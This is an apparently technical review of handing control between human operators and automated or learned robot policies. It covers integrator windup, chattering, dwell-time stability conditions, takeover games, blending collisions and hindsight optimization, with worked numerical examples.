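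Engineers call this build-up integrator windup, and it also happens without a human takeover. Åström and Murray simulate a car on cruise control meeting a hill so steep that full throttle barely restores its speed. The integral term keeps growing for 20 seconds while the throttle is fully open. When the car reaches its set speed, the controller is still commanding more than full throttle, so the car overshoots and takes about another 15 seconds to settle. A human takeover has the same effect as the throttle limit because in both cases the controller's output has stopped influencing the machine.

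One remedy, tracking, corrects the integral term continuously while the controller is disconnected:

rate of change of integral term = integral gain × error + tracking gain × (actual output − controller's output)

In the valve example, a tracking gain of 10 makes the controller's output settle at 3.05, where the tracking term exactly balances the accumulating error. The bump on return is 0.05 instead of 3, and the software does not need to know in advance when the operator will switch. A higher gain would bring the output closer to 3, but Åström and Murray caution that too high a gain lets measurement noise reset the integral term wrongly.

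The textbook chapter describes an alternative in which both sources command only changes to the output, and these changes are added to a shared running total. Switching changes which source adds to the total but leaves the total at 3. A joystick that commands small shifts of a robot's hand works the same way, as does the anchored mapping of *Hand-in-the-Loop*. The method does not suit a proportional-only controller, because its output would no longer have a fixed relation to its error.

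Such measures are routine in industry. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes a factory controller that recalculates its integral term during manual operation. If the controller has no integral term, it adjusts a constant called the bias, which would become 2 in the example. The bias keeps that value after the switch, so it can hold the system away from its target for as long as automatic control lasts, as the finger offset from an anchored mapping can.

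Bumpless transfer guarantees only that the controller's first command matches the operator's last. In the example, the controller's output starts at 3 and then climbs because the error is still 0.5 after the return. If the operator was holding the valve at 3 because a pipe downstream was leaking, the controller gradually undoes that decision, which is harder to notice than a bump.

### What carries over to learned policies

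Setting the integral term to 2 works because the output is a simple sum and the integral term can be adjusted freely. A learned policy's output instead comes from a large neural network, and there is generally no practical way to find an internal state that would make its first action equal the person's last one.

Many policies also have little memory to correct. The policy that Ai and colleagues run on the Franka arm uses only its two latest observations, taken 30 times a second, so observations from before a correction drop out of its input almost immediately. The main source of windup is the queue of planned actions, which many systems delete. *HELP* (2026), a system in which remote operators step in to help many robots, clears the queue at a takeover and keeps the robot in standby until the operator's headset data are synchronised.

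Two ideas from the older work still apply. One is to start from the last command. Franka's arms enforce a version of this by refusing any motion that starts far from the arm's current position. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid* (2026) applies it to the human side with an anchored mapping for the operator's glove. Lin and colleagues also interpolate between the policy's successive predictions, which removes jumps that occur without any handover.

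The other approach is to give the controller data on what the machine actually did. Some classical controllers estimate the machine's state partly from the commands they have sent, and those estimates go wrong when the machine executes something else. Åström and Murray solve this by supplying the executed command. *ReDex* does something similar with measurements. During a correction, its policy still receives the measured angles of all the joints, including those of the fingers the operator is pushing, so it plans from the hand's actual posture. A policy that takes its own previous action as an input would need to receive the executed action instead.

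Real-time chunking, Black and colleagues' method of joining one action chunk to the next, comes closest to bumpless transfer for the policy. The system could be designed to fix the first few actions of the new plan to the person's last commands when they release control, so that the plan continues the motion already under way. The more unusual that motion is for the policy, the less likely the plan is to be sensible.

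The classical methods leave out that dependence. An ordinary valve controller gives a reasonable output over a wide range of conditions, but a policy may fail in a situation unlike its training data even if the command is continuous. Michalewski, Miłoś and Osiński, in *Learning to Run challenge solutions* (2018), encountered this problem when training a simulated human body to run. They had one policy that was good at jumping and another that was good at sprinting. Switching directly from the jumper to the sprinter left the body in a state that the sprinter had not learned to handle, and the body fell. A linear ramp from one to the other worked, but it had to last 150 steps. The ramp helped mainly by giving the body time to reach a posture that the sprinter could handle, which matching the first command would not have done.

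*Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025) avoids the handover by keeping every controller connected. The person pushes on a handle mounted on the robot's hand while the policy keeps running, and a compliant controller lets the push deflect the arm from the policy's path. The person can also feel the motion the policy is commanding, which a full takeover would hide. However, the person has to keep pushing to hold the arm away from the policy's path, because the policy keeps returning to it.

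## Repeated switching and instability

Ramps and bumpless transfer smooth a single handover, but many systems hand over repeatedly, which causes other problems. Authority can flip back and forth many times a second, and alternating between two controllers that each work well alone can drive a machine further and further from its target.

### Chattering

SAPS compares the person's input with an activity threshold of 0.001 at every control step. Suppose a worn stick rests near the threshold and electrical noise makes its reading alternate between 0.0008 and 0.0012. Under the Takeover rule, the policy has full control on one step and the person has it on the next. If the policy commands 75 centimetres a second, the executed command jumps 15 times a second between 75 and almost zero. This rapid switching, which engineers call chattering, makes the arm shake and move at about half the speed the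 policy intended.

Under Blending, the command alternates between 75 and about 37.5 centimetres a second, so each jump is half as large. The proportional rule, which sets the person's share equal to the size of the push, does not chatter here because the two readings give almost the same α. Raising the threshold only makes the flipping happen at stronger pushes. At a threshold of 0.1, a person pushing gently at about that strength would cause the same flipping.

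Chattering can also occur when software decides who is in control. Chiou and colleagues first built their mixed-initiative switcher around a single threshold. The software compared the mobile robot's speed towards its destination with the speed an idealised planner would have chosen, and smoothed the difference over time. When the smoothed difference passed 7 centimetres a second, the software switched control to the other controller, human or autonomous. The researchers had tuned the smoothing and the threshold on recordings of earlier trials so that the software would switch at about the times operators had chosen to switch. In a pilot with a few participants, it still switched so often that they abandoned the design.

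The smoothing may have made this worse. Each update kept 94% of the old average, so a controller that had just taken over started with the poor score of the one it replaced. The replacement switching rule used fuzzy logic, which sorts measurements into overlapping categories such as "medium" and "large" error. It switched only if the error was large and the robot was not reversing, since a reversing robot is probably already recovering.

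### Unstable switching between stable controllers

A controller is stable if it brings the machine back to its target after a disturbance. Switching between two stable controllers can still be unstable, even without noise in the input.

Suppose two numbers, x₁ and x₂, describe how far the machine is from its target. For a car, they might be its distance from the centre of the lane and its error in heading. If a controller reacts in fixed proportion to these errors, a 2 × 2 matrix gives the rate at which they change. TU Delft's *Modeling & Control of Hybrid Systems*, a set of lecture slides, uses this pair:

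A₁ = [[−1, 10], [−100, −1]]

A₂ = [[−1, 100], [−10, −1]]

Under A₁, x₁ changes at the rate −x₁ + 10x₂, and x₂ changes at the rate −100x₁ − x₂. Both matrices have the eigenvalues −1 ± 31.6i. The real part makes the errors decay as e^(−t), with t in seconds, and the imaginary part makes the state circle the target about five times a second. The path is a shrinking ellipse about 3.2 (√10) times as long as it is wide, with its long axis along x₂ under A₁ and along x₁ under A₂.

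Now suppose A₁ is in control whenever x₁x₂ is negative and A₂ whenever it is positive. From x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, A₁ carries the state from the narrow side of its ellipse to the long side, where x₂ is about −3. A₂ then takes over with the state on the narrow side of its own ellipse, so the distance from the target grows again. Each quarter turn lasts 0.05 seconds and multiplies the distance by √10 × e^(−0.05), or about 3.

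| Time | Distance from target, A₁ throughout | Switching as described | Switching the opposite way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 s | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 s | 0.91 | 9.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.15 s | 2.7 | 27 | 0.03 |
| 0.20 s | 0.82 | 82 | 0.008 |

The last column uses the same two controllers but swaps the regions where each is in control. The errors then shrink much faster than under either controller alone. The timing of the switches matters as well as their number.

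No driver changes authority 20 times a second, but the example also works at a slower pace. Dividing every entry in both matrices by 20 makes each quarter turn take one second, and the distance still grows about threefold with each one.

A dwell time, a minimum time between switches, prevents the growth. Under either matrix, the stretch of the ellipse can multiply the distance by at most √10 while the decay multiplies it by e^(−t), so after a controller has been in charge for t seconds, the distance is at most √10 × e^(−t) times what it was. This factor is less than 1 once t exceeds 1.151 seconds, so holding each controller for at least 1.16 seconds guarantees that the errors die away, however the switches are otherwise timed. The guaranteed reduction per turn is under 1% at 1.16 seconds and 84% at 3 seconds. In the slower version of the example, the required dwell time is about 23 seconds.

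### The same test for blending

When the two commands are fixed proportions of the errors, blending them with a constant α blends the two matrices in the same way. Every fixed blend of A₁ and A₂ is stable, because the real part of its eigenvalues is always −1. Another pair gives the opposite result:

B₁ = [[−1, 10], [0, −1]]

B₂ = [[−1, 0], [10, −1]]

B₁ and B₂ are both stable, with −1 as their only eigenvalue. Their equal average, [[−1, 5], [5, −1]], has eigenvalues −6 and +4, and the positive one makes errors grow about 55-fold every second. Under B₁, x₂ pushes x₁ away from the target but x₁ has no effect on x₂, and under B₂ the reverse is true. The blend contains both influences, so each error increases the other.

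Unequal shares can also cause instability. With weight α on B₂, the larger eigenvalue is −1 + 10√(α(1 − α)), which is positive for every α between about 0.01 and 0.99. A ramp from B₁ to B₂ passes through this range. If both errors start at 1, a 2-second linear ramp makes them grow more than 300-fold, although the controllers at both ends are stable.

When B₁ and B₂ alternate every 67 milliseconds, the errors grow at a rate of about 3.9 per second, almost the same as the rate of 4 per second under the equal blend. Rapid switching acts on a machine much like a blend, so a system that chatters between two controllers may in effect be blending them unintentionally. When B₁ and B₂ take equal turns, the errors die away only if each turn lasts longer than about 3.6 seconds.

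A linear system is stable under every switching pattern if and only if it is stable under every way of varying the blend over time (Morris, 2025, *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability*). Stability under every switching pattern therefore requires each fixed blend to be stable, but A₁ and A₂ show that stable fixed blends are not enough.

Morris also proved that testing repeating switching patterns is not enough in general to establish stability. He constructed a system with four controllers and four state variables in which the errors die away under every repeating pattern, but a pattern that never exactly repeats can keep them from dying away. Neither switching nor blending is stable by default, and a limited set of test runs cannot establish whether either is stable.

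### Common Lyapunov functions and average dwell time

The standard proof of stability uses a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number, like the energy of a swinging pendulum. The number is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it grows without limit as the state moves away. If it falls along every path the machine can take, the machine must end up at the target.

According to TU Delft, a switched system is stable under any switching pattern if and only if it has a common Lyapunov function, meaning a single function that decreases under every controller. Finding such a function is harder than stating the condition.

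For matrices, the usual function to try is quadratic, V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a constant matrix to be found. It works if AᵀP + PA is negative definite for every controller's matrix A, because V then always falls. Software can search for a suitable P efficiently. A failed search doesn't prove that switching can cause instability, because some pairs of matrices are stable under any switching but have no quadratic function that works for both. One such pair is [[−1, −1], [1, −1]] and [[−1, −10], [0.1, −1]]. Stable matrices that commute, meaning their product is the same in either order, always have a common quadratic function.

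A₁ and A₂ have no common Lyapunov function of any kind, because switching between them in a certain pattern is unstable. Each has its own Lyapunov function, V₁ = 10x₁² + x₂² for A₁ and V₂ = x₁² + 10x₂² for A₂, which falls as e^(−2t) while its controller is active. At a switch, the analysis changes to the other function, whose value can be up to 10 times larger.

In general, if the value falls at a rate γ between switches and rises by a factor of at most ν at each one, the errors die away when the average time between switches is longer than

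ln ν / γ

For A₁ and A₂ this is ln 10 / 2, or 1.151 seconds, the same as before. Because the condition applies only to the average time between switches, two switches can come close together if longer gaps elsewhere make up for them. A person who releases control by mistake could then take it back immediately.

*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) applies this condition to control loops that AI agents can reconfigure while they run. In its simulated example, the required average time between switches was 1.30 seconds, and frequent switching between individually stable arrangements made the system unstable. Delay lowers the effective decay rate γ, and halving γ doubles the required time. Controllers that change their own parameters while they run also need more time between switches.

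### Why a human makes the conditions hard to check

All these conditions require a description of each controller, but a person has no fixed control law. A driver may steer gently on an empty road and sharply when a lorry pulls alongside, and may change how they steer as they learn what the automation does.

Kaustubh, Willemsen and Mazo (2016), in *The modeling of transfer of steering between automated vehicle and human driver*, addressed instability from repeated switching by assuming a fixed linear model of the driver, including a muscle delay. They combined it with models of a car and an automated steering controller, and calculated that the average time between switches should be at least 5.13 seconds. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 140 metres in that time.

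They then simulated a 3-metre lane change. When control switched every second, the steering torques and sideways acceleration kept oscillating. When the automation steered for 5 seconds, the driver for 15 and the automation again for 10, the oscillations died away. The rapid switching did not make the oscillations grow without limit. This is consistent with the theory, since the condition guarantees stability above 5.13 seconds but does not imply instability below it.

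However, Kaustubh and colleagues calculated the figure of 5.13 seconds for a model of a "relaxed" driver. Tripling the model's gain, which sets how strongly the driver reacts, gave a "stressed" driver whose torque oscillated more. If the real driver changes from one to the other during a takeover, the figure may no longer apply.

*Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (Wu, Zhao and Yu, 2025) models a driver who changes at random between two modes, one for easy conditions and one for difficult conditions. The software can only estimate which mode is active. Wu and colleagues' controller adds its own acceleration to the driver's and, in a statistical sense, keeps disturbances from growing as they pass to the car behind, even when the estimate is sometimes wrong. The proof still requires a known control law within each mode and known rates of change between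 modes. In simulations based on recorded traffic, the controller reduced speed disturbances and shortened lane changes. Wu and colleagues chose to add the two accelerations partly because they see frequent transfers of authority as the main drawback of switching.

*Multiple Controller Switching Concept for Human-Machine Shared Control of Lane Keeping Assist* keeps the switching but has a supervisor move authority smoothly between two controllers with different goals. Its Lyapunov stability proof covers the driver and the car together, but it holds only if the driver behaves as the model assumes.

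The growth under A₁ and A₂ came from a rule that chose the controller according to the machine's state. People do the same when they take over because the machine seems to be going wrong. Their switches are therefore not randomly timed, and a pattern that causes growth could repeat.

Another lane-keeping simulation tested the effect of more frequent changes in the driver's intentions. A person steered with a joystick while watching the car's position in the lane, and the software added the joystick signal to its own steering. As the minimum time allowed between lane changes became shorter, the person and the automation came into conflict more often and both made larger control efforts, even though the rule for combining their commands stayed the same. The increase in conflict and effort does not prove that the system is unstable.

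### Hysteresis

Hysteresis is a simpler remedy for chattering than the stability proofs. It uses one threshold for switching on and another for switching off. Suppose a person takes over when the stick reading rises above 0.10 and releases control only when it falls below 0.05. A reading that wobbles between 0.06 and 0.12 then causes one takeover and no release. To rule out repeated switching, the gap between the thresholds has to be wider than the wobble. A tremor that moves the stick between 0.03 and 0.12 would still switch authority on every swing.

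Robot-gated training uses the same idea to reduce the burden on the human supervisor. The earlier SafeDAgger calls the supervisor when it predicts that the policy's action will differ from the supervisor's by more than a threshold. It returns control at the same threshold, which often causes frequent switching. *LazyDAgger (2021)* returns control only when the difference falls below a second, lower threshold. It measures this difference instead of predicting it, since the supervisor's actions are available by then. In simulated tasks, it needed far fewer switches than the methods it was compared with.

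*ThriftyDAgger (2021)* also sets a stricter condition for returning control than for requesting help. To regain control, the policy must agree closely enough with the supervisor and have a low estimated risk of failing the task. This is partly intended to make interventions longer, because each change of mode interrupts the supervisor. But a return condition can be too strict, as in Tang and Zhi's box-opening test, where LazyDAgger never gave control back correctly.

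Hysteresis does not limit how often large movements switch authority. Someone who moves the stick back and forth between 0 and 0.2 triggers a takeover and a release every time. A dwell time limits how often authority can switch, but applying it to takeovers is dangerous because an arm moving at 75 centimetres a second travels 37.5 centimetres during a half-second wait.

Designers can avoid this by delaying only the releases, as Ai and colleagues do. A long enough delay on one side can also satisfy the average dwell-time condition. For A₁ and A₂, each period of human control would have to last just over 2.3 seconds, twice the required average, because the policy might be in control for only an instant.

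### Takeover games

Thresholds and dwell times limit switching but do not assess whether a particular handover is worth making. Banik and Hovakimyan use a cost calculation to decide this in three papers, beginning with *Flip Co-op (2025)*. They model the human and the automation as players in a cooperative game who both aim to minimise the total cost over a fixed number of steps. The cost includes how far the machine is from its target and a penalty for switching, which represents mental effort, shifting attention and the risk of the transition.

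At each step, both players choose whether to act or stay idle. Acting reduces the human's payoff by h and the automation's by a, whether or not control changes. When the automation is in control, control passes to the human with certainty if both act and with probability p if only the human acts. Control returns to the automation only if both act.

Let D be the expected future cost with the automation in control minus the expected future cost with the human in control. A large positive D means that the human would do better. When the automation is in control, comparing the costs gives these conditions:

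- A human takeover attempt is worth its price if pD is at least h, so D must be at least h/p.
- The automation should also act, to make the takeover certain, if the extra chance of success is worth more than a, so D must exceed a/(1 − p).
- A solo attempt is therefore best only when D lies between h/p and a/(1 − p), and this range exists only if p is at least h/(h + a).

When the human is in control, releasing control to the automation is worthwhile only if the automation's advantage is at least h + a. The two switching directions therefore have different thresholds, and the gap between them works like hysteresis.

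For example, take h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, the values in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams (2026)*. The critical p is 0.6. If p is 0.7, the human should try alone when D is between 0.43 and 0.67, and both should act when D is higher. If p is 0.3, a solo attempt is never best, and a joint handover, which costs 0.5, is worthwhile only when D exceeds 0.5. Under the published theorem, both sides act as soon as D exceeds a/(1 − p), which is 0.29 here. At D = 0.4, the handover would cost 0.5 and save 0.4, so the theorem's rule switches too early when p is below the critical value.

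The two 2026 papers also interpret p differently. *Principled Authority Switching* treats it as the likelihood that the human will intervene, while *Flip-Team (2026)* treats it as the chance that an attempt succeeds, which may be reduced by a slow interface, for instance. The calculation fits the second interpretation, since the human incurs h before learning the outcome. However, the proposed method for estimating p counts how often the human chooses to override, which is weak evidence of whether attempts succeed.

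*Principled Authority Switching* simulates three seconds of a small quadrotor's descent to a target height. A formula stands in for the human and corrects errors faster than the automation, but at a higher cost. During the descent, p changes from 0.3 to 0.7 and then to 0.4. The costs are averages over 1,000 random starts.

| Rule | Total cost | Switches per run | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
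| Always automation | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Always human | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Human takes over when the error exceeds a threshold | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |
| Game-based policy | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |

The game-based policy had a 6% lower cost than permanent human control and an 11% lower cost than permanent automation. The threshold rule had the highest cost, which Banik and Hovakimyan attribute to unnecessary switches. But the threshold rule switched about half as often as the game-based policy, so poor timing is a more likely explanation. Since p was below 0.6 for 17 of the 30 steps, the early switching in the theorem may also have kept the game-based policy from reaching the lowest possible cost.

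In *Flip-Team*, a simulated car had to return to the centre of its lane at 15 metres a second. The game-based policy reduced the worst-case cost by 18.65% compared with permanent automation, from 270.19 to 219.79. Permanent human control already achieved 222.54, so choosing when to switch lowered the cost by only about 1% more. In a simpler example, the result depended heavily on p. The critical value was 0.636, solo takeovers first became worthwhile when p was about 0.68, and at 0.9 they were best on 32 of the 40 steps.

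*Flip Co-op* simulated a drive along a straight road, round a left-hand curve and onto another straight. The switching cost was highest on the curve, where p rose from 0.1 to 0.8 before falling again. Depending on the settings, the best policy either left much of the drive to the automation, including the curve, or kept the human in control for most of the drive. The paper also allows the two players to have different costs. However, its solution requires them to agree on D, and therefore on how much better one of them would do than the other, which they disagree about in many real takeovers.

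None of the three papers includes tests with people. Their policies also time handovers without considering smoothness. The switching penalty does not depend on the size of the command jump, so a policy can hand over control when the two commands differ most. The calculation could include the jump with little change, because in these linear models the squared difference between the commands has the same mathematical form as the switching penalty. A designer would still have to set a minimum time between switches separately.

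## What blending costs

Blending avoids some of the problems of switching because it never has to take all authority from one side at once. But the machine then carries out a command that neither the person nor the policy gave. A blend of two stable controllers can be unstable, as with B₁ and B₂. Blending also causes problems in ordinary movements around a table.

### Two safe plans and a collision

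Suppose a jug stands 16 centimetres ahead of the robot's hand, between it and the cup. The person steers round the jug's left side, commanding 3 centimetres left and 4 forward at each step. The policy steers round its right side, commanding 3 right and 4 forward. After four steps the hand is level with the jug, and must be at least 8 centimetres to one side to miss it. Either plan alone puts the hand 12 centimetres to the side. With α at 0.5, the sideways commands cancel and the hand moves straight into the jug. The hand hits the jug at any α between about 0.17 and 0.83.

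This arithmetic assumes that neither command changes. In practice, a person would see the jug getting closer and push harder, and a policy that took a new observation might choose the left side once the hand had drifted that way. But neither correction is likely to come in time, because four steps take about a quarter of a second on Zhou and colleagues' arm, and each chunk lasts eight steps.

The collision also happens in working software. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) used a search program to vary the positions of objects and the path of a simulated user, and kept the scenarios that went worst. In one test with one goal, one obstacle and α fixed at 0.6, the hand hit the obstacle when the simulated user and the robot had chosen opposite sides of it, even if the user steered almost perfectly. Because the program searched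 for failures, the test shows that these collisions can happen but not how often.

Choosing a better α does not solve the problem in general. In *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation*, Maeda (2022) recorded a path around an obstacle, then moved the obstacle by different amounts in two scenes. A simulated operator pushed away from the obstacle whenever the robot came close. The highest α that let the operator avoid a collision was 0.1 in one scene and 0.6 in the other.

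### Keeping several plans open

Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, explains the collision with probabilities. He gives every combination of a path for the person, a path for the robot and the movements of any people nearby a score, which is the product of three factors:

- how probable the person's path is, given what they have commanded so far
- how probable the robot's path is, with safe and efficient paths counting as more probable
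- how well the two paths agree, measured as e^(−(difference)²/2γ), where a small γ demands close agreement

The robot then takes the first step of its path in the highest-scoring combination.

Trautman proves that the common formula is a special case of this method. It follows from two assumptions. The first is that the person wants exactly what the joystick reads at this instant, with no uncertainty. The second is that the robot's possible paths form a single bell curve around one best path. If the variance of that curve is v, the highest-scoring command is a blend with

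α = γ / (γ + v)

When γ = 4 and v = 12, α = 0.25. A less certain robot has a larger v, so it sensibly gets a smaller share. Under these assumptions, blending is optimal.

The jug breaks the second assumption because the robot has two good paths, one on each side, with a bad region between them. Trautman shows that when either the person or the robot has more than one likely path, blending each one's best path is generally no longer the best choice for agreement, safety and efficiency together. His theorem is worded a little too strongly, since he also notes that the blend is still optimal when the person's best path and the robot's best path are close together.

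His alternative also considers the robot's second-best path. Suppose the robot gives its path on the right a probability of 0.6 and its path on the left 0.4. The person is heading 12 centimetres to the left of the jug, and the robot's paths pass 12 centimetres to the right of it and 10 to the left. If γ and v are both 12.5, the agreement factor, widened to allow for the robot's own uncertainty, is e^(−(difference)²/50). Each path's score is its probability multiplied by this factor. The right path differs from the person's by 24 centimetres and scores about 0.000006, while the left path differs by 2 centimetres and scores 0.37, about 60,000 times as much. The method still averages, but it first picks the robot path on the person's side, so the hand passes 11 centimetres to the left of the jug.

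Trautman ran no experiments. His second criticism is of systems like Dragan and Srinivasa's, which use the person's input to predict a goal and then blend that same input with a plan for reaching the goal. This counts the input twice, which he calls statistically unsound. The objection matters if α is supposed to be a probability, but it matters less if the designer treats α simply as a choice about how much authority to give the person.

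Flow Reversal Steering, a method from Zhou and colleagues, comes close to the alternative for learned policies. It turns a person's rough command into a nearby action that the policy could have produced itself. Such methods need access to how the policy generates its actions, but SAPS does not. In tests on 11 simulated tasks, with ten runs of each, Zhou and colleagues' Cosine rule succeeded in 93% of runs, compared with 66% and 80% for two older steering methods. An experienced operator corrected the robot throughout the Cosine runs, so much of the advantage may have come from the operator.

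A simpler remedy is a collision guard that ignores unsafe human commands. Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, argues that such a guard discards information that only the operator has. In his example, a crowd blocks a robot's way to a service lift. The operator hears that the passenger lift is coming, knows the crowd is about to clear, and steers straight ahead. The guard overrules the command and sends the robot along the wall, where it gets caught among the people boarding. This is a thought experiment, and many engineers would accept an occasional detour to keep the robot from ever driving at a crowd.

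A guard on human commands would not have helped with the jug because the person's command was safe, so the guard has to test the blended command. If that command fails the test, the software needs a rule for what to do instead, and choosing either original command amounts to switching.

### Pushing against a fixed blend

When the person and the policy command opposite directions, a fixed blend subtracts one command from the other. If the person pushes at full strength while the policy commands a fraction p of full speed, the hand moves in the person's direction at (1 − α) − αp of full speed, where α is the policy's weight. With α at 0.5, the hand moves at a fifth of full speed when p is 0.6 and doesn't move at all when p is 1. With α at 0.6 and p at 1, the hand moves in the policy's direction.

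This probably explains an odd result in Zhou and colleagues' study. In simulation, 14 people did two tasks three times with each method. One task required a long movement opposite to the policy's direction.

| Method | Success | Workload (0 to 100, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick only | 44.0% | 49.0 |
| Blending (α = 0.5) | 44.0% | 53.1 |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 32.2 |
| Cosine | 75.0% | 31.1 |

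Blending was no better than no help. But on the real arm, with different tasks, it cut the workload score from 53.8 to 38.5, so a fixed blend can help a lot when the policy is heading in roughly the right direction.

The usual remedy is to lower α when the person disagrees, as Cosine does, or as they push the stick harder, as the proportional rule does. Under the proportional rule, against a policy at full speed, the hand stops when the stick is 62% of the way over and moves the person's way beyond that. Around that point, the hand's speed changes more than twice as fast with stick position as it does under manual control, so fine adjustments are harder. Both rules avoid cancellation by giving the person nearly all the control in a conflict, which brings back the command jump that switching causes.

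### Losing track of whose motion it is

Under a blend, the same push can produce different movements. With α at 0.5, a half push forward contributes a quarter of full speed, and the rest comes from a policy command the person cannot see. If the policy changes its plan while the person holds the stick still, the robot's hand changes direction. The person may mistake this for their own error and correct it, and the policy may then respond to the correction.

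A switched system has a different problem, usually called mode confusion. Either the person or the software fully controls each movement, but the person may be wrong about which. They may think they are still steering after the software has taken back control, or sit back while the arm waits for them. A light on the joystick can show which mode is on, but it can't do the same for a blend, because the person would need to know the policy's command as well as α. Haptic shared control gives some of this information by touch, since the driver feels the motor's pull separately from their own effort.

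Maeda compared blended and switched control using the same autonomous controller, which pulls the robot towards its goal like a damped spring. With blending, the software added the person's command to the controller's. With switching, any input gave the person full control and paused the controller, which then resumed from wherever the person left the robot. Eleven people new to the system drove a simulated mobile robot with both methods and with plain manual control, completing 15 runs per method on each task.

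The two versions produced similar times, collisions and amounts of human input, but participants' ratings differed more. They found the alternating version less tiring than manual control, both when reaching for objects and avoiding moving obstacles. The added version showed no reliable advantage over manual control, and opinions of it in the obstacle task split between the best and worst scores. Maeda suggests that alternation helped without making people feel they had lost control. However, with 11 participants, the differences are only just statistically significant.

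### Confident and wrong

Many systems raise α as the robot grows more confident, which gives the person the least authority when the robot is confidently wrong. Suppose the robot chooses the glass when the person wants the cup. Under Dragan and Srinivasa's distance measure, its confidence still grows as the hand nears the glass, because the measure depends only on how close the hand is to the object the robot has chosen.

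*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* describes a version of the timid mode in which α rises from 0 to 0.6 as confidence rises from 0.4 to 0.8. With the same 40-centimetre cut-off as before, α is 0.6 once the hand is within 8 centimetres of the glass. If the policy still commands full speed, the hand moves towards the glass at a fifth of full speed even when the person pushes away with full force. In the aggressive mode, the robot takes over completely at a confidence of 0.4, which it reaches 24 centimetres from the glass. The person can then regain influence only if their pushing changes the robot's prediction.

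Delay makes this worse for remote operators. Trautman imagines an operator who sees a gap closing ahead and steers right, but the command arrives a second late. The software gives the old command less weight, while the autonomy, which cannot yet detect the danger, assigns high confidence to its route through the gap. A confidence-weighted blend therefore sends the vehicle through the middle, and it has to swerve later.

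Agreement-based weights handle this better because they depend on the conflict, regardless of how sure the robot is. Smith and colleagues' rule does the same when the person pushes hard. The drawback is that the robot defers to an accidental or mistaken push as much as to a good correction.

### Giving the person the decisions

The value of α can also depend on the robot's situation. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice, 2021) gives the person more authority at decision points, where the robot has several reasonable options. The jug is one decision point, and the place where the hand could go to either the cup or the glass is another.

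To find these points, the software computes the direction in which the robot would move for each candidate object. It draws a bell-shaped curve around each direction, narrower when that object seems more likely, and adds the curves. If one sharp peak stands out, either the directions are similar or one object is clearly the most likely target, and the robot should lead. Otherwise, the person should lead.

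A neural network, rather than a fixed formula, produces the executed command. It learns by trial and error, with a reward of 10 for reaching the object and penalties of 10 for hitting the obstacle and 2 for leaving the workspace. A further penalty grows with the executed command's distance from the person's command at decision points and from the robot's command elsewhere. The robot's command here is the one for the object the person really wanted, which the software learns at the end of each run.

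In a simulated reaching task, the trained network followed the person while they chose a side of the obstacle, followed the robot past it, followed the person again while they chose an object, and then let the robot finish the grasp. The test used four kinds of simulated user, with 15 runs each.

| Simulated user | Successes, learned rule | Successes, direct control | Collisions, learned rule | Collisions, direct control |
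|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small random errors | 14 | 14 | 0 | 1 |
| Larger random errors | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Heads straight for the object | 13 | 11 | 2 | 7 |
| Misjudges where the object is | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Without the penalty for disagreement, the network did worse than direct control for the user who headed straight for the object, with 10 successes and 9 collisions.

The rule addresses the averaging objection well, because the person decides which side to take before the robot takes over. It helps less when the software wrongly assigns a high probability to the glass, because there is then one sharp peak and the robot leads. No real people took part, so the study doesn't show whether users would notice or mind control switching three times in one reach.

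### Hindsight optimization

The remaining response is to take the person's input into account when choosing the robot's action, without first settling on one goal. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* does this with hindsight optimization, which has three stages at every step.

The software first updates a belief, which is a probability for each object the person might want. For each object, it calculates how much more the person's push costs than the best possible push towards that object. The likelihood of the push falls exponentially with this extra cost. Say the cup and the glass start at 0.5 each, and a push to the left costs 0.2 more than the best push for reaching the cup and 1.2 more than the best push for reaching the glass. The likelihoods are e^(−0.2), or 0.82, and e^(−1.2), or 0.30, so the cup's probability rises to 0.73. A second, similar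 push raises the probability to 0.88. Only the person's inputs update the belief, because the robot's own movement towards the cup would otherwise keep raising the cup's probability.

The software then computes the cost to go for each object, which is the total future cost of reaching it from the current position. Javdani and colleagues used a cost that is constant while the hand is far from the object and falls in proportion to distance once it is close, so the cost to go is mainly the remaining travel time. If the robot could grasp an object in several ways, the software uses the one with the lowest cost to go.

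Finally, it averages these costs, weighted by the belief, and chooses the movement that lowers the average fastest. Suppose the cup is 30 degrees to the left of straight ahead and the glass is 30 degrees to the right. If both are equally probable, the sideways pulls cancel and the robot moves forward at 87% of its assisting speed, which helps with either object. If the probability of the cup is 0.73, the robot also moves left at 23% of its assisting speed. A blend that assists only when confident about the goal would give no help at the start.

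An exact solution would also have to consider how each of the robot's movements might affect what the person does next and what the robot would learn from it, which is too much to compute while the arm is moving. The shortcut is to assume that the person's goal will become known immediately after the current step, so the software can evaluate each object separately. The robot therefore never moves just to find out what the person wants. Javdani and colleagues consider this acceptable because the person keeps supplying information anyway.

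The robot adds its command to the person's without weighting either by α, so the person can always influence the motion, but the two commands can still cancel.

### Tests of grasping and feeding

Javdani and colleagues first compared their method, hindsight optimization, with a version of Dragan and Srinivasa's blending that used the distance measure of confidence. Ten people, all with experience in robotics, used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, once with each method. Hindsight optimization was faster (p = 0.006) and needed less joystick movement (p = 0.021). But the participants felt more in control with blending and tended to prefer it, although the preference was not statistically significant. One participant who noticed the gain in speed added, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own."

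Their recorded movements suggest why opinions differed. Some people who liked the method adapted by letting the robot do most of the reaching while they nudged it towards the right object. People who preferred blending often pushed against the robot's help.

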